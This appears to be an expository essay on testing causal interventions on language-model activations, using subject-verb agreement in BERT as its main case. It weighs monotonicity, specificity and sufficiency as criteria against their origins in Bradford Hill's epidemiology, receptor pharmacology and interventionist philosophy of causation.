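# Monotonicity, specificity and sufficiency as tests of causal interventions on a model's internal representations

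## Changing a model's internal state, and when the change counts as faithful

A causal intervention on a language model is a change to the numbers it computes internally, made while it runs to see how its output is affected. Interpretability researchers change the part of the internal state that they think represents a concept, and if the model's behaviour changes, they infer that the model represents the concept and relies on it. This inference can be wrong, and three conditions help check it. The effect should grow with the strength of the intervention (monotonicity), stay confined to the concept in question (specificity), and be large enough to support the claim (sufficiency). The conditions come from different literatures, and no single standard combines them.

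Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. In "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", the blank needs "is" because the subject, "author", is singular, even though the plural "teachers" is closer to the blank. A model that fills such blanks correctly must somehow track whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where the model does this.

### What there is to change

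Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token position a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers in the vectors are the model's activations. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each position carries a running total through the stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and write the vector at a given layer and position as h. In the basic version of BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, h has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers.

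After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To measure an effect, an experimenter needs a quantity called the readout. For subject number, an obvious readout is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is positive when the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

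Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that individual units in a network commonly take part in several concepts at once, so any one of the 768 numbers may not represent plurality by itself. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector v in the same 768-dimensional space, such that moving h along v makes the subject "more plural" and moving it the opposite way makes it "more singular".

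The idea that such directions exist is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", and count 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 against 11 in 2023. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector per concept present:

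h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this were exactly right, a researcher could add or remove the vector for "plural" without changing any other concept in the sentence. The strength of a concept would be the projection of h onto the concept's direction, meaning how far h extends along that direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states that this ideal requires concepts that do not logically interfere to have directions at right angles to each other, under a suitable measure of angle.

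How far real models meet the ideal is an open question, and it probably has no single answer. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are linear directions, is hard to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as one of the nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. For example, in a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy at one layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses. A good result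 for subject number in BERT's eighth layer therefore lends little support to the claim that some other model has a direction for honesty.

Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept is linear, the direction recovered from a finite sample may pick up other factors that happened to occur alongside it.

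### Steering, ablation and interchange

Most interventions on activations are variations on three operations.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv, with v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over sentences with plural subjects, μ₋ is the average over sentences with singular subjects, and the multiplier α is the dose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this "difference of means" method, which is common but not the only one.

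Ablation removes whatever h has along the direction. With v̂ for v scaled to length one,

h ← h − (v̂·h)v̂

An interchange intervention takes its new value from a second run of the model. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence, say one with a singular subject, and on a source sentence with a plural subject, and then gives part of the base run the value it had in the source run. Geiger and colleagues define the operation for any set of internal variables. For a single direction it comes to

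h_base ← h_base − (v̂·h_base)v̂ + (v̂·h_source)v̂

Suppose singular subjects sit at about −2 along v̂ and plural ones at about +2, and the two averages differ in no other way, so v has length 4. For a sentence at −2, ablation moves the coordinate to 0, where it carries no information about number. An interchange with a source sentence at 1.7 moves it to 1.7, a value that a real plural sentence produced. Steering with α = 1 moves it to +2, and steering with α = 3 moves it to +10, far beyond anything an ordinary sentence produces. An activation's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs. Interchange always keeps the coordinate inside that range because it copies a value from an ordinary input. Steering can push the coordinate outside it, but α is adjustable, so steering is the natural choice for studying how the effect depends on dose.

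Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran this experiment on BERT with a hybrid of these operations. They trained a linear classifier to separate singular from plural subjects, took its weight vector as the first direction, and erased that direction from the data. They repeated this to get up to eight perpendicular directions, which span a "number subspace". Then they subtracted α times each hidden vector's component in this subspace. Setting α = 1 ablates the component, while α = 2 reflects it, turning −2 into +2. The effects were strongest at α = 5, which reverses the component's sign and makes it four times as large.

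Applying the edit at every position in the sentence at layer 8 reduced BERT's verb accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's position never reduced it below 57.5%.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

One might conclude from a result like this that BERT represents subject number along these directions and uses it to choose the verb. That conclusion contains at least four separate claims.

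1. Subject number is decodable: a probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on the activations, can tell singular subjects from plural ones.
2. The edit changes behaviour: after the intervention the model prefers the other verb.
3. The edit works through number: the model prefers the other verb because it now treats the subject as having the other number.
4. On ordinary sentences, with nobody interfering, the model chooses its verb by means of these directions.

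Being able to decode a concept from a model's internal state does not establish that editing that state will have any effect. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can detect, from its use by the rest of the model, which takes an intervention to detect. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability claims need the vocabulary of causal inference, describes a common problem in which a probe scores well on a direction but steering along it fails. Some mismatch between decoding and steering is to be expected when directions overlap, because the best vector for reading off a concept can then differ from the vector that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy".

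A change in behaviour does not by itself show that the edit worked through the concept. A vector that raised the score of the word "are" would flip the verb in our example without acting on the subject's number. Joshi and colleagues make this distinction for refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If an edit changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that she has found the refusal mechanism. Hao and Linzen have somewhat stronger evidence for subject number. In sentences where only the subject shows its number, editing just the subject's position in layers 0 to 6 drove accuracy to nearly zero. That position is several words away from the blank, and the edit can affect the verb only through what later layers compute from it, so a direct increase in the score of "are"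 is a poor explanation. However, they compared only "is" with "are". A stronger test would check whether "have" also gains on "has", and "themselves" on "itself", as one would expect if the model now treated the subject as plural.

The difference between an intervention that works through a concept and one that shows how the model ordinarily uses it is the least obvious of the three. Geiger and colleagues give the extreme case of a part of the activations that takes the same value on every input. Steering it to a new value could change the output, perhaps usefully. But the model cannot be using that part to tell singular from plural, since it never varies, and an interchange intervention there would do nothing, because every source sentence supplies the same value. Milder versions seem likely in practice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the embedded verb "admires" also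 shows that the subject is singular. Hao and Linzen found that in such sentences, editing the subject's position had no effect on the main verb, and neither did editing the subject and the embedded verb together. Whatever BERT relied on there was spread more widely.

Writers on steering disagree about how much of this matters. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) holds that steering methods already satisfy the criteria for causal interventions, since they make controlled changes to specific variables and have predictable effects. Geiger and colleagues, who have a formal theory of when a simple causal account matches a network, reply in effect that steering may reveal how to control a model's reasoning without revealing how the model reasons. Much of the disagreement comes from different purposes. A reliable change in behaviour is enough for someone who wants a politer chatbot, but not for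 someone who wants to show that the model represents politeness and uses it.

An intervention is faithful to the extent that it changes a model's behaviour by changing the target concept as the model itself represents and uses it. The target concept is the property the researcher claims to have changed, such as subject number. In that example, the edit has to affect behaviour through the model's representation of number, and the model has to use that representation in the same way without the edit.

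The word "faithful" has two older uses in the field, both of which apply to descriptions of a model. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out some task, such as the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit examines. A circuit is faithful to the extent that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it. They can establish that without knowing what concept, if any, the surviving parts represent. An explanation, written or otherwise, is faithful when it accurately describes the reasoning that produced the behaviour. An intervention, by contrast, is an edit to the model, and whether it is faithful depends on how the edit produced its effect.

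### Other ways the verb could have flipped

When the researcher steers with her plural direction and "is" becomes "are", the result has possible explanations other than her claim that the model stores subject number there and uses it. Monotonicity, specificity and sufficiency are each mainly useful for ruling out one of these. Versions of all three appear together in Mechanistic Validity, an online catalogue of criteria for claims about model mechanisms, last updated in May 2026. Its overview, *The Five Validity Types*, lists graded response, selectivity and effect magnitude among six criteria that it draws from pharmacology. This is one group's proposal, and other researchers divide the criteria differently.

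The dose she chose may have worked by chance. Steering usually involves some searching because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues put it, too small a multiplier does nothing and too large a one degrades the model beyond repair. With a dozen layers, several positions, a free choice of α and only two verbs to choose between, some setting may well flip the verb by accident. The monotonicity condition is meant to address this possibility. If v really carries plurality, then adding more of v should not make the subject less plural, at least over some stated range of doses, whereas an accidental flip at one setting gives no reason to expect the same result at nearby settings. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2 — Graded Response* names testing only one or two strengths as the common failure and sets a minimum of seven. Hao and Linzen tried three (2, 3 and 5) and found larger effects at larger doses.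 This fits monotonicity, but three doses provide limited evidence, and all three are at or above the dose where they already expected the verb to flip.

The direction may also affect something other than number. The intervention may simply damage the model, which is easy to miss with a two-way readout because a model too damaged to track the subject will still pick "are" about half the time. Hao and Linzen accounted for this by counting a fall to 50% accuracy only as erasing number, and they required a fall towards zero before claiming to have written in the opposite number. Another possibility is that the direction partly represents a correlated concept. If the plural sentences in the researcher's sample were mostly about groups of people and the singular ones about objects, then v points partly towards people, and that may be why the verb flipped.

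Specificity is meant to rule out two other explanations for an intervention's effect, general damage to the model and a change to a correlated concept. Testing it involves two comparisons. The first compares the intervention's effect on the task with its off-target effects. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E3 — Selectivity* defines this as the ratio of the effect on the task to the effect off the task at the same strength. (It reserves the word "specificity" for whether the component itself is specific.) The second compares the intervention with a control direction that is matched in size and site but carries no information about grammatical number. Hao and Linzen made versions of both comparisons. When they edited words other than nouns and verbs along the number subspace, they found no change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The same operation along a random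 eight-dimensional subspace multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. This is strong evidence against general damage, but their edit is proportional to whatever a vector already has along the subspace, so words with little number information may have been changed less. The random subspace also doesn't help rule out the correlated concept, because it has no particular connection with groups of people either.

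Finally, everything she says about the direction may be true, but the effect may be too small to support her claim. Suppose steering shifts the logit difference towards "are" on every sentence, at every dose, with no side effects, but "is" still has the higher logit nearly every time. She has then found something the model is sensitive to, but not how it chooses verbs. Hao and Linzen read much of the earlier work this way. The largest effect in one 2021 study of the same question was no more than 35 percentage points, which suggested to them that the linear encoding was a fairly small part of how the model represented number. Averages can also mislead. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews findings that steering which works on average can have a negligible or even reversed effect on individual inputs.

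The condition for this case is sufficiency, meaning that the effect is large enough for the claim made. Mechanistic Validity requires the effect to be larger than that of a random control of the same size and also large in absolute terms, since an effect can easily exceed the control's and still be small. Much of the causal literature uses "sufficient" differently, for an intervention that produces the behaviour on its own. That property is causal sufficiency, and a large effect does not by itself establish it.

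## Origins of the three criteria in epidemiology, pharmacology and the philosophy of causation

All three criteria are older than language models. Epidemiologists used versions of them to decide whether smoking causes lung cancer, and pharmacologists used other versions to work out what a drug does to a tissue. Their reasons for using the criteria may not apply to a model's activations, because an epidemiologist usually cannot decide who smokes, whereas a researcher who steers a model decides exactly how much of a direction to add.

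### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

In January 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture, *The environment and disease* (1965), on how to recognise the causes of occupational illness. He supposed that investigators had found an association, say between dust in a workshop and a lung disease, that chance could not plausibly explain. He offered nine "viewpoints", which later writers often call criteria, for them to consider before concluding that the dust causes the disease. Three of these, strength, specificity and biological gradient, are the forerunners of sufficiency, specificity and monotonicity respectively.

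Bradford Hill put strength first on his list because a strong association is harder to explain by confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so makes them occur together. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at twenty to thirty times. Any other explanation would need a factor so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that investigators should easily detect it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers, and Bradford Hill found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise contributed to that difference. He added that weak associations can be causal too, since few people who carry the meningococcus fall ill with meningitis.

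Whether an effect counts as large depends on the question. Among the doctors Bradford Hill had studied, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 per 1,000 for those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The difference is about two deaths per 1,000, and the ratio is about 32 to 1. He thought the difference was the right measure for counting the deaths smoking causes, but that the ratio was far more informative about whether smoking is the cause.

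Hill's example of specificity was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses, where national rates predicted about one death and a fraction of one. Other cancers appeared on 11 death certificates, against 10 or 11 expected, and all remaining causes accounted for 67 deaths, against 72 expected. If the workers had just been poorer or sicker than other people, deaths from these other cancers and causes should have been high as well.

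Bradford Hill warned against relying too heavily on specificity. Contaminated milk spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases, so an investigator who required each cause to produce only one disease would have wrongly ruled out the milk. Critics objected that smoking's association with lung cancer was not specific, because smoking seemed to raise the death rate from many causes. Bradford Hill replied that if deaths from other causes rise by 10%, 20% or even 50% while deaths from lung cancer rise by 900–1,000%, the association is still specific in its magnitude. This comparison of increases is similar to the selectivity ratio in Mechanistic Validity.

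Austin Bradford Hill illustrated biological gradient with the death rate from lung cancer, which he observed rises linearly with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. He thought this added a great deal to the comparison of smokers with non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, the causal hypothesis might have survived, but it would have had to be more complicated.

Bradford Hill rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and said of his nine viewpoints that "none can be required as a sine qua non". He meant them to help investigators judge whether some other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. Anyone who treats monotonicity or specificity as a strict requirement therefore goes further than he did and needs a separate argument for it.

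Epidemiologists have since become more doubtful about the gradient in particular. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, use a simplified example in which overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also spreads tuberculosis. If drinking rises step by step with overcrowding, tuberculosis will rise step by step with drinking, even if drinking has no effect on tuberculosis, because overcrowding is a confounder that increases both. A real cause may also show no gradient if it acts only above a threshold, as allergens can.

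They also think that specificity in Bradford Hill's sense is too rare to be of much use, and recommend negative controls instead. In their example, investigators studying the link between drinking and tuberculosis also look at head lice, which overcrowding can cause but drinking cannot. If drinkers still have more head lice after the investigators adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the link between drinking and tuberculosis is suspect too. The same reasoning works with an exposure that should have no effect on the disease, which is more like a control direction.

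### Dose and effect in pharmacology

Pharmacologists usually set the dose themselves, so their situation is nearer to that of a researcher who steers a model. They commonly describe the result with the Hill equation:

E = E_max · Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + EC₅₀ⁿ)

E is the effect and C is the concentration of the drug. E_max is the largest effect the drug can produce, and EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of it. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is. The response is much more like a switch at n = 4 than at n = 1, because going from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes a threefold increase in concentration instead of an 81-fold one.

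*Cooperative Binding* recounts that A. V. Hill, who is not the Hill of the argument about smoking, devised the equation for oxygen binding to haemoglobin. He chose it because it fitted the data, so a good fit does not reveal the mechanism. It also cannot establish monotonicity, because the curve always rises when n is positive. A researcher who fits the equation to her steering results has assumed monotonicity and has to check the individual points to test it. The curve flattens at the top because a monotone effect can stop growing, as long as it does not reverse.

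Early receptor theory explained such curves simply. According to *A binding question*, a history of the idea, A. J. Clark held between the wars that a drug's effect is directly proportional to the number of receptors it occupies. Stephenson (1956), in *A modification of receptor theory*, dropped this assumption and proposed that drugs differ both in affinity, meaning how readily they bind, and in efficacy, meaning how strongly they activate the receptor once bound. Colquhoun's *Stephenson* (2005) gives the formula as R = f(e·p), where R is the response, p the fraction of receptors occupied, e the efficacy and f an unspecified function. A drug with zero efficacy can occupy every receptor and produce no response of its own. If efficacy is high, occupying a small fraction of the receptors can be enough for the full response, and pharmacologists call the rest spare receptors.

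A drug that binds to a receptor without producing an effect is like a concept that a probe can decode but the model does not use. The parallel is loose, since a probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the model, but it explains why pharmacologists would not accept evidence of binding as evidence of effect.

Stephenson thought that experiments could measure affinity and efficacy separately, and here he made a mistake that took three decades to surface. Higham and Colquhoun (2024), in *The affinity–efficacy problem*, explain it with a model in which a bound receptor can flip into an active shape. Flipping keeps the drug attached, so a more effective drug also appears to bind more tightly. If K_A is the concentration for half-occupancy when no flipping occurs, and ε is the ratio of active to inactive receptors among those bound, a binding experiment measures

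K_eff = K_A / (1 + ε)

With K_A fixed at 100 nanomolar, the measured value is 50 nanomolar when ε is 1, about 4.8 when ε is 20, and about 0.1 when ε is 1,000. The apparent binding changes 500-fold even though the drug's fit to the binding site stays the same.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in a language model. Within a single pass, information runs from earlier layers to later ones, so later layers can't alter the activation at the edited site. The problem does arise when the model generates text, because its output becomes part of its input. If a researcher steers the model towards politeness and measures the "politeness" activation on later words, the measurement partly reflects the effect of the polite text the model has already written.

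A further difficulty is that the tissue contributes to the effect. Black and Leff, in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983), defined a drug's efficacy in a given system as

τ = [R₀] / K_E

where [R₀] is the total concentration of receptors and K_E is the concentration of drug-receptor complexes that produces half the system's maximum effect. In the simplest case, the most that a drug can achieve is τ/(1 + τ) of that maximum.

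Suppose an experimenter destroys 90% of the receptors in each of two tissues, which divides τ by ten. In the first tissue, where τ starts at 100, the greatest achievable effect falls from 99% of the system's maximum to 91%. In the second, where τ starts at 1, it falls from 50% to 9%. The first tissue loses less of its response because it had a large receptor reserve. However, the concentration it needs for a half-maximal response rises about ninefold, which an experimenter who tested only a single high dose would miss.

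The equivalent in a language model is an important component that has backups. Removing it may barely change the output, while removing a less important component with no backup may change it a lot. So a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because the size of the effect also depends on the rest of the network.

Affinity and efficacy are hard to separate even in pharmacology. GraphPad, which makes curve-fitting software, warns in its documentation that a single dose-response experiment cannot determine both. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* argues that τ itself combines the drug's power to activate the receptor with the amplification that follows.

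Some drugs are thought to activate one signalling route from a receptor more than another. Onaran, Ambrosio and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic errors in detecting biased agonism*, tested seven existing methods for telling this bias apart from differences in amplification. They applied all seven to different measurements of the same receptor interaction, where no real bias was possible. The methods still produced statistically significant bias, and their results often conflicted. Two new methods, which compared the drugs' maximum effects without fitting a receptor model, gave far fewer false positives. One of them used only the drugs' rank order.

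Uneven amplification doesn't change the rank order of effects, as long as a larger signal always produces a larger effect. The same is true of a language model's readouts. If "is" and "are" are the only options, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "are" from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The two steps are equal in logit difference but not in probability, though both measures increase each time. This is a reason to require only that the effect never reverses, without specifying the exact shape of the curve.

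The idea of a therapeutic window also comes from pharmacology. It is the range of doses between the first useful effect and the first unwanted one. The corresponding range for steering is the usable range, where steering produces the target effect without off-target damage.

### Ideal interventions, fat hands and tuning dials

A pharmacologist can know the dose exactly and still be wrong about what the drug acts on. Philosophers of causation have a more general version of this worry. On the interventionist theory of the philosopher James Woodward, X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, an ideal intervention on X would change Y. Everything then depends on what makes an intervention ideal, and Woodward sets four conditions:

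1. The intervention changes X.
2. It takes full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
4. It does not vary together with any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

Let X be the model's representation of subject number and Y its choice of verb. Steering does not meet the second condition, because it adds to the value of X that the sentence has already produced. An interchange intervention comes closer because it replaces that value. Steering's failure to meet the condition probably does little harm, since the researcher knows how much she added.

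The third condition is much harder to meet. In an example that goes back to Locke, pounding an almond changes its colour but also its texture and other properties, so a change in its taste should not be attributed to its colour. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it changes several causes at once. Intervening on a plural direction is fat-handed in the same way if the direction also represents groups of people.

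An intervention is fat-handed, and breaks the third condition, if it affects the verb by a route that bypasses number. If it also makes "themselves" more likely relative to "itself", that side effect doesn't break the condition, because the change in number causes it. The definition of an off-target effect therefore has to exclude whatever follows from the change in the target concept.

Woodward also has an account of causal specificity, a term with two meanings. In the first, a specific cause has few effects besides the one of interest, which is roughly what Bradford Hill meant and what specificity means for steering. In the second, a specific cause gives fine-grained control over its effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what the listener hears than its on-off switch, because the dial determines which of many stations plays and the switch determines only whether the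 radio plays.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, turned fine-grained control into a number. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) Σ p(e|ĉ) log₂ [ p(e|ĉ) / p(e) ]

The first sum runs over settings of the cause and the second over values of the effect. The hat on C means that an experimenter sets the cause rather than just observing it. A switch that she sets to on and off equally often carries at most one bit about what comes out of the radio, while a dial that she sets equally often to each of eight stations carries three bits.

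The information carried by a radio dial with eight stations depends on how often the listener uses each one. If she leaves it on one station 93% of the time and gives the other seven 1% each, the dial carries only about 0.56 bits. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. A claim that steering gives fine control must therefore specify a range of doses and how often each occurs. Specificity also depends on the readout. If the only outcome is which verb has the higher logit, there are two possible results, so even a perfect direction for grammatical number can only switch between them. With the logit difference as the readout, the same direction might give graded control.

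Neither fine-grained control nor monotonicity implies the other, though they sound alike. If the stations were shuffled along the dial, it would still carry three bits, but turning it would no longer raise the frequency steadily. An effect that jumps once and then stays constant is monotone but offers hardly any control. Mutual information also doesn't capture everything Woodward meant by specificity, since *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* treats it as one dimension among others.

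A related distinction in biology, between instructive and permissive causes, seems useful here. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses cases where a single protein triggers the development of an entire body part. Biologists say that the protein only "permits" the outcome, because the details come from elsewhere. A steering vector that makes a chatbot write a long, elaborate apology might also be only a trigger, in which case the elaborate wording would not be evidence that the vector encodes those details.

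### What changes when the researcher sets the dose

Bradford Hill expected experiments to give the strongest support for a causal claim, for instance by reducing workplace dust and seeing whether illness declines. A researcher who edits activations is already running an experiment. She chooses the edit's strength, α, so nothing in the sentence can influence it, and she can run the same sentence with and without the edit. If everything else stays fixed and the verb changes, the edit changed it. No confounder drives both α and the verb, so she doesn't need a dose-response gradient to rule one out.

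GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, typically starts randomised trials at a high rating and observational studies at a low one. Shimonovich and colleagues describe how a dose-response gradient can then raise the rating of an observational study, on the grounds that it makes confounding less likely.

Confounding can still enter through the direction. Suppose the researcher's plural direction is v = 3n + 2g, where n stands for number and g for groups of people. Steering adds 3αn + 2αg, so both parts grow together as α rises. A steadily rising curve is just as likely if g flips the verb as if n does, and testing more doses won't solve this problem, which is the same one as in the overcrowding example. Ruling out g requires a test of specificity. Specificity is therefore the criterion that carries over best from epidemiology, at least in its modern form as a set of negative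 controls.

Bradford Hill's criterion of strength applies less well to interventions on a model's representations. He trusted a strong association because an unnoticed confounder was unlikely to produce one. But a researcher can often get a larger effect by raising the dose α, so a large effect at an arbitrary dose shows little. Effect size is more useful for testing whether the direction, at doses comparable to those ordinary sentences produce, does enough to account for the behaviour she is explaining. Even then, backup mechanisms elsewhere in the network may hide a real contribution.

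An experiment can already show that an effect exists, so the gradient is evidence about the effect's form. It helps rule out a result that depends on one lucky choice of dose, and it shows where on the dose scale the response occurs. In the earlier example, singular subjects sit at about −2 along the direction and plural ones at about +2. If the logit difference climbs steadily as the coordinate moves from −2 to +2, the model is responding to differences of the size found in ordinary sentences. If the logit difference doesn't change until the coordinate reaches +10, the edit may be changing the verb through a mechanism that no ordinary sentence uses.

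## Why the effect should grow with the strength of the intervention

The monotonicity condition guards against mistaking an accidental flip in the model's prediction at one intervention strength for an effect of the concept. To test it, the researcher reruns the same sentences with other multipliers on her plural direction, which takes very little extra work. Larger multipliers should move the prediction at least as far towards "are", and negative ones should move it back towards "is".

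People who steer models often assume that the effect grows with the strength of the intervention. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, describe the usual expectation that a strength of +1 induces a behaviour, −1 removes it, and values in between have milder effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, expected a direction that works well to produce a "monotonic and increasing" curve.

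### The definition, and the shapes that satisfy it

Let R(α) be the readout at dose α, averaged over a fixed set of test sentences. The effect is monotone from dose a to dose b if, for every pair of doses in that range,

α₁ < α₂ implies R(α₁) ≤ R(α₂)

A researcher has to state the range of steering strengths over which the effect should grow, because strong enough steering ruins any model's output. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) uses a range that runs from negative to positive strengths and stops where the output degrades.

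Curves of different shapes satisfy the definition of monotonicity. A linear curve rises by the same amount for every unit of dose. A saturating curve, such as the Hill equation, levels off, and a threshold curve stays flat until some dose and then jumps. A completely flat curve also qualifies because it never reverses, so monotonicity alone does not show that the intervention has an effect. Requiring a strict rise would exclude the flat curve, but also a real effect that has reached its ceiling.

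### What a linear representation predicts

The linear representation hypothesis makes a more exact prediction, which is easiest to derive when the researcher edits the last vector h, just before the model computes its logits. Each token has a fixed output vector w, and its logit is w·h. Write t for "are" and u for "is". After steering, the logit difference is

D(α) = (w_t − w_u)·(h + αv) = D(0) + α(w_t − w_u)·v

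This is a straight line in α. Its slope does not depend on h, so every sentence should have the same slope, and sentences should differ only in where their lines start. If "is" and "are" are the only options, the probability of "are" is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the dose:

p(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D(α)))

Suppose the logit difference starts at −2 and rises by 0.8 per unit of dose.

| Dose α | Logit difference | Probability of "are" |
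|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

As the probability nears 1, each further unit of dose adds less to it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) therefore objects to comparing slopes, because their ratio changes with the dose and fails near a ceiling. It instead measures how far the curve shifts along the dose axis. In the example, a context that lowered the starting logit difference to −2.8 would shift the curve one unit to the right, so reaching any given probability would take one more unit of dose.

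The sigmoid also depends on having only two answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that with a full vocabulary most tokens' probabilities can rise and then fall even while every logit changes linearly.

Real transformers depart from the straight line in two ways. First, most of them rescale the final vector to a standard length before computing logits. If v is at right angles to h and αv is as long as h, the sum is 41% longer than h, and rescaling leaves the logit difference 29% smaller than the line predicts. Second, an edit at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear steps before reaching the output. The response to a small edit is still close to a straight line, as for any smooth function, but the error can grow with the size of the edit. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, derives bounds on how quickly this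 approximation degrades.

A straight line is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly every random direction has some non-zero value of (w_t − w_u)·v and so also produces a line, though usually a shallow one. The vector w_t − w_u produces the steepest line of any direction of its length, yet it flips the verb without acting on the subject's number. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters in practice, since it reports that applying the model's output weights directly to intermediate activations strongly predicts where steering will work. One reading is that steering succeeds mainly where a direction already lines up with particular output words.

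A good choice of readout can reduce this worry. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a vector that only raised the score of "yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. They also varied the number N of worked examples in the prompt, and modelled the log-odds of the persona's answer as

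log-odds = a·α + b + γN^(1−k)

where a, b, γ and k are fitted constants. Steering should therefore produce a sigmoid in probability and should add to the effect of the examples. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual ones at doses left out of the fitting. The equation also predicted how many examples the model would need, at a given dose, before it favoured the persona's answer (a correlation of 0.97). This is fairly good evidence that steering and ordinary examples act on a common quantity, which is closer to faithfulness than a rising curve alone.

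Bigelow and colleagues' results are weak evidence for monotonicity, because their main analysis covered only doses where the model's belief changes monotonically, from −3 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Their results describe the shape of the curve inside that range. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) scored the effects of steering on 67 behaviours and found only minor departures from a straight line, but it too measured them within dose windows calibrated for each behaviour.

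### What a curve can rule out

The simplest reason to test many doses is that a consistent rise across them is less likely to occur by chance. If a direction had no systematic effect and the readouts at different doses were unrelated noise, three readouts would still come out in rising order one time in six, but seven would do so only one time in 5,040.

These odds overstate the evidence, because neighbouring doses produce similar activations and therefore similar readouts. An accidental effect at α = 2 probably extends to 1.9 and 2.1, so the doses have to be far enough apart that an accidental effect at one wouldn't carry over to the next. Testing several doses also stops protecting against accidental results if the researcher tries every layer and reports the one with the tidiest curve, because she is then selecting for curves that are tidy by chance. Tan and colleagues avoided this by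 choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the curves on another.

The test is more demanding when the concept comes in degrees. A birth year, unlike the choice between "is" and "are", can take many values, and a long series of them is unlikely to fall in the right order by chance. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) edited activations along single directions that predicted such quantities and found that the answers changed correspondingly in every model examined. Monotonicity could not show whether the directions were specific to birth years, but large side effects suggested that some of them represented numerical size in general.

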